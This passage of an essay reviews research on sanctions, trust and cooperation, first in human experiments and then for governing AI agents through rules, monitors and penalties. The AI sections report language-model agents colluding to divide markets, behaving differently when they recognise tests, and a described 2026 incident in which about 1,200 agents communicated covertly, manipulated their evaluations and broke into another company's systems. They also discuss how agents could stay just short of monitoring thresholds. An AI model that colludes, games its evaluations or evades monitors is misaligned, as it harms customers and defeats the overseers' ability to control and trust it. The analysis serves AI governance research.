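In the experiments described so far, sanctions changed what agents did. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) studied how a binding contract changes what people think of each other. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* illustrates their idea with two rival companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting manufacturing process. The chief executives come to trust each other if they rely on each other's word and both keep it. With a formal contract, each may assume that the other complies only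 because of the contract.

Malhotra and Murnighan had people deal with a partner under binding contracts, unenforceable contracts, or no contract, and then removed the contracts. People who had relied on binding contracts attributed their partner's earlier cooperation to the contract, and their trust fell once it was gone. Removing unenforceable contracts reduced trust less, because people still gave the partner credit for keeping them.

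This can be a perfectly sensible inference. Suppose 60% of builders are honest and always finish a job, and Ann pays a deposit to one she has never met. If nothing happens to builders who disappear with deposits, a dishonest one finishes the job only 20% of the time. When hers finishes, the chance that he is honest rises from 60% to

0.60/(0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 88%.

Now suppose a stiff penalty makes dishonest builders finish 95% of the time. Ann is much safer, because 98% of jobs get finished instead of 68%. But when her builder finishes, the chance that he is honest rises only to 61%. She has learned almost nothing about him, so if the penalty disappears, she will be nearly as uncertain as she was on the first day.

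In this example the penalty keeps Ann's trust from growing but does not reduce it. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) argue in *Undermining trust and cooperation* that sanctions can reduce trust, because they suggest that other people act out of self-interest. In their experiments, some groups faced a penalty for not cooperating. After the researchers removed it, members of these groups trusted one another less than people who had never had a penalty. They also found that the penalty undermined cooperation when trust had initially been high.

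In two experiments, Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found that cooperation fell significantly once rewards and penalties ended, and that lower trust in other group members helped explain the fall. A moral appeal to cooperate worked as well as the incentives, and its effect was more likely to last.

Groups may then find it hard to do without sanctions. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) told members of some groups how well their group was cooperating. Members of groups that already had a sanctioning system supported it strongly whatever they heard. Having the system also made them more pessimistic about what their group could achieve. The researchers suggest that having a sanctioning system can make a group need one.

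Linda Molm, Nobuyuki Takahashi and Gretchen Peterson (2000) asked whether risk helps trust to grow. Some of their participants negotiated exchanges under binding agreements. Others gave something to a partner without knowing whether the partner would give anything back. The participants without guarantees came to trust their partners more and felt more committed to them. A partner's good conduct also raised their trust more than it did under binding agreements, as we would expect from the example of Ann's builder.

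Kuwabara, in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, cites most of these experiments as evidence that enforcement can undermine people's intrinsic motivation to cooperate. That fits the generous agents in Falk and Kosfeld's game, but Malhotra and Murnighan's participants had mainly changed their minds about their partners, whose motives may not have changed.

Robbins (2016) tries to reconcile these results with the view, common among economists and political scientists, that constraints create trust. He argues that constraints increase trust, but only to the extent that people attribute the other person's good conduct to the situation. Yamagishi would call this assurance, and it should disappear with the constraint. A drop in trust after a sanction ends therefore does not by itself show that the sanction did damage. Showing damage requires a comparison with people who never faced the sanction,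 which Mulder and colleagues provided.

### Punishing people who contribute nothing

The strongest evidence in favour of sanctions comes from public goods games, which resemble Yamagishi's experiment with punishment funds. Members of a group choose how much money to put into a common fund. The experimenters increase the fund and divide it equally among the members, but each member earns more by giving nothing. Many people will contribute if others do, a norm that Fehr (2004) and a co-author call conditional cooperation in their review. They stop giving when they see others taking advantage of them, so a few selfish members can lower contributions across the group.

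Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) let group members punish one another. Players in groups of four each had 20 units to keep or contribute. After seeing what the others contributed, a member could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Nobody could therefore profit from punishing, but most people did it at least once. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, while in the last round without it, about three-quarters contributed 5 or less.

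Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end almost everyone had joined it, including many who had begun as free riders, and its members contributed nearly everything they had. Contributions in the other group fell to almost nothing. People were reluctant to join a group that could punish them until they saw how well its members did.

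A fine reduced cooperation when an investor threatened it but raised cooperation when group members imposed it on one another. Fehr and Rockenbach attribute this contrast to legitimacy. Someone who pays to punish a free rider mostly benefits other people, whereas an investor who threatens a trustee is trying to make money. The timing also differs. Group members punish people who have already given little, so generous members have little reason to feel accused. A minimum or an advance threat applies to everyone, including people who would have behaved well.

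Reviews of many experiments confirm that sanctions increase cooperation while they are in force. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 results and found that punishment raised cooperation by about 0.7 standard deviations and rewards by about 0.5, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Mulder's own experiments are among the best evidence that sanctions undermine trust, but both findings can be true. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, in *Institutions and Cooperation*, compared structural features of the games used in such experiments and found that sanctions and communication increased cooperation most.

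However, punishment can increase cooperation and still leave the group worse off. Suppose four people have 20 coins each and the experimenters double whatever they contribute to a shared fund. If punishment raises contributions from 73% to 80%, the group gains 5.6 coins a round. But if each punishment costs the punisher 1 coin and the punished player 3, two punishments a round cost the group 8 coins, for a net loss of 2.4.

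In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. Their 7,100 participants played under 360 conditions, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% in the main experiments, and from 74% to 82% in a second set run to check the results.

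A group's welfare score runs from 0 if nobody contributes to 1 if everyone contributes everything. Punishment reduced the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the main experiments. In the second set it fell from 0.72 to 0.68, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce. The effect differed greatly between conditions. In the second set, punishment reduced welfare from 0.72 to 0.40 in one condition and increased it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

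Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of how well punishment worked. The effects of many features also depended on one another. For example, longer games made punishment more effective, but the size of this effect depended on whether players could communicate. The researchers' models used these patterns to predict the results of new experiments better than laypeople or experts did.

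The finding that punishment raises contributions has therefore held up very well, but punishment makes groups better off only in some settings. Part of the reason may be that Alsobay and colleagues' groups contributed almost three-quarters of their money without punishment, so punishment could raise contributions much less than in Fehr and Gächter's groups, where contributions had collapsed.

In a review of 83 studies, *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) found that punishment raised contributions more in societies where people generally trust one another. One might expect the opposite, since nothing else would make people contribute where trust is low. Perhaps people in trusting societies are more likely to direct punishment at free riders, and free riders there are more likely to accept that they deserved it. A comparison of 18 societies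 can't establish the reason, because trusting societies also tend to be richer and better governed.

### Taking a first risk

Groups in these games cannot avoid one another. In ordinary life, people who distrust a stranger can refuse to deal with them, and then they never learn whether the stranger was reliable. Hardin and the sociologist Carol Heimer argue that institutions help by limiting what people can lose.

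According to Cook's summary, Heimer argues that people can make dealings safer by reducing either their uncertainty about others or their own vulnerability. Traditional communities mostly reduce uncertainty by keeping track of reputations, while modern societies more often reduce vulnerability through enforceable contracts and insurance. Such contracts and insurance come from distrust, but they let people take tentative steps and gather information, and trust may follow.

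Coleman's condition for a worthwhile bet shows how much a limit on losses can matter. Suppose Ann would gain £200 by hiring an unknown builder instead of her usual one, but could lose a £2,000 deposit. She should hire him only if his chance of finishing the job is above 2,000/2,200, or about 91%. If a deposit scheme would refund all but £100, his chance need only be above 100/300, or about 33%. She can then hire people she would otherwise have turned away, and find out what they are like.

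How much Ann learns about a builder depends on how the institution protects her. If a penalty is severe enough to keep nearly every builder honest, she can't tell which ones would have been honest without it. A refund that the builder doesn't have to pay for leaves him as tempted to cheat as before, so Ann learns more about him if he finishes the job. But somebody has to pay for the refunds, and a scheme that never pursues builders who disappear will attract more of them. Most real institutions combine the two kinds of protection, so people get some safety but lose some information about who would be honest without it.

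Heimer's main case shows what people do when the law offers no protection. Before the US Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, a network called Jane helped women find doctors who would perform illegal abortions. A woman could not sue if the doctor was incompetent, and the doctor risked prosecution if the woman talked. Jane could do little about this vulnerability, so it reduced uncertainty by questioning women afterwards about how the doctors had treated them and building its own record of who was competent.

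Evidence from business broadly supports Heimer but is not very strong. *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) describes a long debate about whether contracts between firms crowd out trust. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports on a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, which found that formal contracts and close working relationships tended to go together. But managers who get on well may find it easier to agree on a detailed contract. *Macro-Level Institutions and Micro-Level Economic Behavior* (2024), which combined data from 1,126 laboratory experiments in 51 countries, has the same problem. People behaved more generously in the experiments when their country's government was more effective, but something else may have improved both.

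Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, avoided this problem by varying trust and enforcement separately. In laboratory markets of seven principals and ten agents, principals offered wages and asked for a level of effort. Agents who accepted could still work as little as they liked. Before the 15 rounds began, the researchers showed some principals real examples of agents who had worked hard in earlier sessions, and others examples of agents who had not.

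When principals could break their wage promises, they usually did, and agents responded with little effort. Trusting principals did no better than distrustful ones. When wage promises were binding, trusting principals offered more and got more effort in return. But many agents took the higher wage and did the minimum, so generous offers weren't profitable on average, and the principals gradually reduced them.

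Trust had a large and lasting effect only when promises were binding and principals could also recognise agents from earlier rounds. Trusting principals then offered high wages, saw who worked well, and kept making good offers to those agents. Distrustful principals offered low wages from the start and never discovered which agents would have repaid a better one. (Effort in the trusting markets fell sharply near the end, as one would expect in a repeated game with a known last round.)

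These results support the claim that institutions let trust begin, but they also show that an institution may achieve little if people are too suspicious to try it. A government that improves its courts without persuading anyone to use them may see no more trade than before. However, enforcement in this experiment bound only the principals. A lazy agent risked losing good offers but faced no punishment from a court. In Hardin's terms, the successful pairs had come close to encapsulated interest, with the help of institutions. Bartling and colleagues also tested stronger enforcement and found that it could replace trust.

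### Enforcement that is neither weak nor strong

In *More Order with Less Law*, Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck (2001) explain how both views of sanctions could be right. In their model, some people dislike breaking a contract and others don't mind. Over time, the population shifts towards whichever kind earns more. The results depend on how likely a court is to enforce a contract.

Suppose a buyer and seller each gain £40 if the seller keeps the contract. If the seller breaks it and no court intervenes, the seller gets £100 and the buyer is £20 worse off. If a court does intervene, the buyer still receives £40 and the seller ends up with nothing.

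| Chance that a court enforces the contract | What a seller expects from cheating | What a buyer expects from a known cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | £10 | A gain of £34 |
| 50% | £50 | A gain of £10 |
| 10% | £90 | A loss of £14 |

At 90%, cheating earns less than the £40 from an honest deal, so even sellers with no scruples keep their contracts. At 10%, cheating is very profitable for anyone who finds a buyer, but buyers avoid sellers they suspect. If buyers can judge sellers well enough to turn away more than five cheats in nine, honest sellers earn more than cheats, so honesty becomes more common.

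At 50%, the court protects buyers well enough that they can expect a small gain even from a cheat, so they have no reason to look for honest sellers. Cheats therefore find as many buyers as honest sellers do, and they earn £50 a deal instead of £40. The court doesn't punish cheats enough to stop them, so honesty declines.

Bohnet and colleagues tested this with low, medium and high levels of enforcement, and found that people were least likely to keep their contracts at the medium level. Neuroscience Marketing's *Stronger Contracts, Less Trust* presents the experiment as evidence that stronger contracts can reduce trust, but that is true only when enforcement rises from low to medium. High enforcement made people reliable again, though for a different reason than at the low level.

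The Haifa fines may be an example of the same trap, since they were definite enough to replace whatever had been restraining parents but too small to deter them. But the process was different. Bohnet and colleagues' model requires only that cheats earn more than honest people when nobody checks whom they are dealing with, and it does not depend on anyone feeling insulted or mistaking a fine for a price.

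Weak enforcement produces the good result only if buyers can tell something about how honest a seller is. Villagers usually can, but in a city a buyer may have no idea which sellers are honest. With a 10% chance of enforcement, such a buyer should deal with a stranger only if at least about 26% of sellers are honest. If fewer are, trade stops, and if more are, buyers will deal with strangers and cheats can profit because buyers can't tell them from honest sellers. A city therefore can't make its sellers as honest as those in a village by weakening its courts.

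## Can sanctions make AI agents reliable?

Companies increasingly use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as agents that trade, write software or negotiate with other agents. Developers train these models to behave well, and companies add written instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training and instructions aren't enough. They propose governing AI agents much as a bank governs its clerks, with published rules, monitoring and penalties that are meant to work whatever the agent values.

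They give several reasons to doubt that training is enough. A model may learn a goal its developer didn't intend. In one experiment, an AI system learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system ran past it to the right-hand end. A model may also behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Finally, agents that seem harmless individually may collude when they meet.

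### Rules with an "or else"

The proposal begins with a public file of rules, which Pierucci and colleagues call a manifest. Each rule specifies whom it covers, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. For example, every firm in a market must choose its output independently or receive a warning. A prompt that merely forbids collusion sets no penalty, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

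A second file, the governance graph, lists the standings an agent can have (such as active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them. The system then works as follows:

1. The agents act, and the system records what they do.
2. A monitor called the Oracle compares the record with the rules and opens a case if it finds evidence of a breach.
3. The rules determine how the agent's standing should change.
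4. An enforcer called the Controller checks that the graph permits the change and applies the penalty, which may take money from the agent or block some of its actions.
5. An agent that behaves well for long enough returns to good standing.

In the mathematical version, the institution subtracts a sanction from whatever the agent gains by breaking a rule. If the Oracle catches every breach and the sanction is larger than the largest possible gain, no agent profits from a breach. If the Oracle misses some breaches, the deterrence condition requires a larger sanction.

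Pierucci and colleagues claim that their approach scales better to large numbers of agents. Among 100 agents, 4,950 pairs might collude, and anyone relying on the agents' values would have to examine every pair. The rules need checking only once, however many agents they cover. But a more capable agent may find a more profitable breach or a better way to hide one, so someone would have to check the rules again whenever the agents changed.

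### Two firms and two products

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in a companion article with the same main title. Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products. In every round they chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. They were prompted to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits, and kept notes from round to round.

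The experiment replicates a study by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which firms could earn more by colluding than by competing. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each had a different product that was cheaper to make. The price of a product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it on the market. When the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price settles at about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it earns the most by making 60 units, which sells at $70 a unit and earns the firm $1,800 a round. The firms can divide the market this way without communicating.

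The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- In the first, the firms had no rules about competition.
- In the second, each prompt included a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output. It mentioned that someone might monitor the firms, but no penalty followed.
- In the third, the Oracle checked each round for signs such as firms specialising or changing output in step. It was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, so no language model decided who was guilty. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension.

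These fines were large compared with the gain from dividing the market. In the example, each firm earns an extra $356 a round by doing so, while a 35% fine on $1,800 is $630. That fine deters the firms if they expect it in at least 57% of the rounds in which they divide the market. A 100% fine would deter them if they expected it in at least 20% of those rounds.

Each run received a collusion score from 0 to 4, based on how much more specialised the firms were than under competition and how much more each dominated one product.

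| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The small difference between the written ban and no rules could easily be due to chance. When two copies of GPT-5 Mini played each other, they colluded more under the ban, with the average score rising from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced penalties lowered the score in all six combinations of models. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small, fast models from 2025 that are well behind the best models at the end of 2026.

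Announcing the penalties was not enough to deter the firms. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those runs, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. In the deterrence models, an agent that knows a breach would leave it worse off never commits one. These agents seem to have needed some experience of the penalties, or at least of the notices that came with them.

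The collusion score also misses one way of cheating customers. Suppose each firm makes 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. The price is again $70 and each firm earns $1,550, more than under competition. But the firms are less specialised than competing firms would be, so they score 0, meaning no evidence of collusion. Total profits fell by 16% under enforcement, which suggests that the agents weren't doing this on a large scale, although fines account for part of the fall.

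### Did the fines work as incentives?

Besides fines, the agents under enforcement received a notice in the prompt every round with their firm's standing and what to do about it. One notice, to a firm run by GPT-5 Mini, listed $3,028.20 in penalties paid and a current rate of 100%. It also included advice to "diversify across commodities" and the number of clean rounds the firm needed for relief.

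The agents may have changed course because of the fines, or because someone had repeatedly told them, by name, what to do. The results from the written ban can't show which, because the ban was the same every round, didn't mention the firm's own conduct, and included an instruction to maximise profit. A personal notice with no fine attached might have worked much better than the ban.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Some firms could receive the notices with a fine of $1, and others could lose 100% of their profit with no advice on how to avoid it. If the $1 fine worked as well as the large one, the notice was acting as an instruction. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied features of the fines while choosing their final design, but they don't report how those versions compared.

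A company that only wants its agents to stop dividing markets may not care which explanation is right, as long as the Oracle can monitor them. But where the Oracle can't monitor them, an agent that responds only to fines will go back to colluding, while one that follows instructions might not. Raising the fine would have no effect on an agent that had been responding to the advice.

### When models punish one another

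Other studies used public goods games like those in the human experiments and found that punishment doesn't work on language models the way it does on people.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given to people. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose between joining a group with sanctions and joining one without. Llama-3.3-70B almost always chose the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as people had. But people had given 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model gave more than 0.88. A reward cost the giver as many tokens as the receiver gained, so rewards did not directly increase the group's total earnings.

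Models trained to reason at length before answering often did worse. Copies of o1-mini joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average. One copy's stated reason was that the other group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation", so it would earn most by contributing nothing. This is a problem for institutions that agents can choose not to join, but a penalty should influence an agent that reasons this way if it can't leave.

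*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports results that look worse for sanctions. Allowing punishment raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but contributions from Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

Part of the reason was that the models often punished the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment, which should not be expected to encourage contributions. The largest model did tend to punish low contributors, yet contributions still fell by about half a token. That model also kept contributing in the known final round, when a self-interested player would have stopped. It may not have been calculating costs and benefits, in which case the deterrence condition would predict its behaviour poorly.

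Both studies used models that are now old. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments between January and March 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini, and the Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024. Teo notes that more capable models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round, so newer agents may respond to incentives more as economists expect.

A later test gave a manager the power to punish. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) used six models available in June 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 3 and the older GPT-4o. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round. The manager saw what everyone had contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment. Each token spent took 3 from a worker.

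Adding both a manager and messages raised the share of decisions in which Grok contributed anything from 16% to 100%, but messages alone raised it to 95%. Qwen Plus contributed in 62% of cases with messages alone, and in 56% to 76% with both, depending on how the group chose its manager.

Groups that mixed different models provide a better comparison, because they could send messages with or without a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of cases. Without one, they contributed in 80% to 90% of cases in the five mixes that included Qwen, and in 99.5% in the one mix without Qwen. This suggests that a manager can help control a minority of free riders, although each mix had only two runs without a manager.

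Even here, the effect of incentives is hard to separate from the effect of instructions. In another experiment, managers supervised workers from a different model family. Qwen workers contributed in at least 91% of cases, although the results show no punishments or rewards. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make them cooperate, or they may have cooperated because their prompt mentioned a manager.

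The managers also had incentives to misbehave. Seyedin and colleagues found that when the job came with a salary, five of the six models privately offered favours for votes, up from two without a salary. Groups made up of a single model never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections. Bribes and salaries can't influence a simple program like the Oracle in the market experiment, which is a good reason to use one for detection where it can do the job.

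Together, these studies are stronger evidence that language models punish one another unreliably than that they ignore penalties imposed on them. The market experiment is the more relevant test of imposed penalties, but it doesn't show why those penalties worked.

### Agents that can be copied

The firms in the market experiment kept the same identity throughout a run, so a bad record stayed with the firm. Outside the laboratory, operators (the people or companies that run agents) can copy an agent, replace it or change its instructions. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that this weakens the effect of reputation and makes sanctions harder to enforce.

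Suppose an online marketplace suspends a dishonest agent, and the suspension costs its operator $5,000 in future business. With a 5% chance of detection, this deters any fraud worth less than $250. If the operator can open a new account for $50, the suspension costs only $50 and deters only frauds worth less than $2.50. An eBay seller who abandons an account with a bad reputation also loses the premium that buyers pay to established sellers, but an operator with a thousand agents may avoid that loss by switching to another established account.

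Copying can also help the overseer. If 1,000 copies of an agent each commit the same fraud and each has a 1% chance of being caught, the overseer will almost certainly catch at least one. Since the copies run on the same model with the same instructions, evidence against one is also evidence about the others. The overseer can therefore investigate or suspend them all. It would be unfair to treat 1,000 human clerks this way just because they worked for the same bank. But the overseer needs records of which model each agent runs on and who operates it.

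### What does an AI agent have to lose?

The agents in the market experiment had instructions to maximise profit, which a fine lowered. Money might not matter to an agent with a different task. If its instructions are to finish a piece of software by Friday, it may treat a fine as its employer's expense and pay it to meet the deadline.

Pierucci and colleagues' formula assumes that the sanction reduces whatever the agent values, and by more than the agent stands to gain. It therefore doesn't support their claim that the institution works even if agents have arbitrary goals. To set a large enough penalty, the institution has to know roughly what the agent wants. This is easy when the agent wants profit, but much harder when it learned the wrong goal in training, which is the problem that led Pierucci and colleagues to distrust training.

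Whether suspension deters an agent depends less on the agent's goals, because an agent usually needs its tools to pursue any goal. Suspension also prevents harm directly, since an agent that can't make payments can't make fraudulent ones, even if the threat of suspension didn't deter it. The governance graph allows for this because each standing can carry its own limits on what an agent may do. Such limits are more like taking away a clerk's keys than threatening to fine him. They work only if the institution discovers the problem before the agent has done serious damage.

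Pierucci and colleagues also suggest using the institution in training. Developers would let agents interact under the rules, then train new models to imitate the records of those that complied. An agent trained this way might follow the rules out of habit, without considering the penalty. But this again relies on what the model learned in training, so penalties would still be needed for agents whose training had failed.

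### Audits that an agent can recognise

Random audits deter a clerk only if he can't tell them from ordinary business. AI developers have a similar problem with the tests they run before releasing a model. Pierucci and colleagues cite benchmarks showing that language models can adjust their behaviour depending on whether they are being tested or are in real use.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities from a conference in Singapore, call for tests that still work when a model can recognise them. They warn that such a model might hide bad intentions and understate its dangerous abilities.

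Agents may also attack the audit itself. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the system evaluating them. Their operator was watching for something other than the coordination that caused the damage.

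The market experiment avoided the problem of recognisable tests because the Oracle examined the real market in every round. Other institutions could wait until an agent has finished its real work before choosing which parts to examine, as the bank's auditor can with the clerk. But the records have to show the conduct in question. Market quantities are easy to record, but it is harder to record whether an agent gave a customer its honest opinion.

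Publishing the rules creates a further difficulty, because an agent that knows exactly where a threshold lies can stop just short of it. Under one threshold in the market experiment, the two firms could qualify for relief from penalties while each supplied up to 77% of its cheaper product, compared with about 64% under competition. The notices didn't mention this figure, but Pierucci and colleagues want agents and auditors to be able to read the rules in full, so that everyone can predict the consequences of a breach.

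### Making the operator pay

Törnberg's answer to copying is to hold identifiable people or organisations accountable for their agents. His example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that he designed and runs. Operators earn credits when their agents review articles and spend credits when their agents submit them. The record belongs to the operator, so starting a new copy of an agent doesn't erase it. (Törnberg presents the journal as an illustration of his principles and has not yet shown that its rules work.)

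A company has a lasting identity and money to lose, and its interest in keeping that money is well understood. If it had to pay for the harm its AI agents caused, it would have reason to choose reliable agents, limit what they could do and check their work. An institution would then need only to influence the company, as courts and regulators have long done, without knowing what the AI agent wanted or whether it understood the penalty.

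The familiar limits on sanctions would still apply. An operator with $5,000 in the bank can't pay for $1 million of damage, so it has little reason to worry about large accidents unless it must post a bond or buy insurance. Some operators may be impossible to find, especially if they run models that anyone can download and modify.

It may also be unclear which company should pay. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for agents is shared by model developers, the companies that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of these can make agents safe alone. Dividing the penalty among them can leave each with too little reason to act. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm, and its developer could halve this risk for $600. This would prevent $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the developer and the company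 deploying the agent each paid half the damages, the developer would save only $500 and would not do it.

Making the operator pay for all the harm solves this only if the operator can tell a safer model from a riskier one, and so has reason to pay the developer more for the safer one. If the developer pays for all the harm, the operator has no reason to supervise the agent. The best way to divide the payment depends on who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That will differ between an agent with faulty training and one whose operator gave it access to the wrong bank account.

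To penalise a developer, someone outside the company must also know what it is doing. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

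Readers can't check the estimate against that evidence, so they have to rely on METR, as investors rely on an auditor. Shapiro's paradox therefore recurs, with METR as the guardian. Readers would have some reason for confidence if METR also published findings that embarrassed the company. But a reviewer that needs a company's permission to see its data could lose that access by being too critical, even if the company pays it nothing. A second reviewer, chosen by someone other than the company, could examine the withheld evidence and say whether it supported the first reviewer's conclusions. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did this for pollution readings, and a second reviewer could do it here without publishing anything that would help a competitor.
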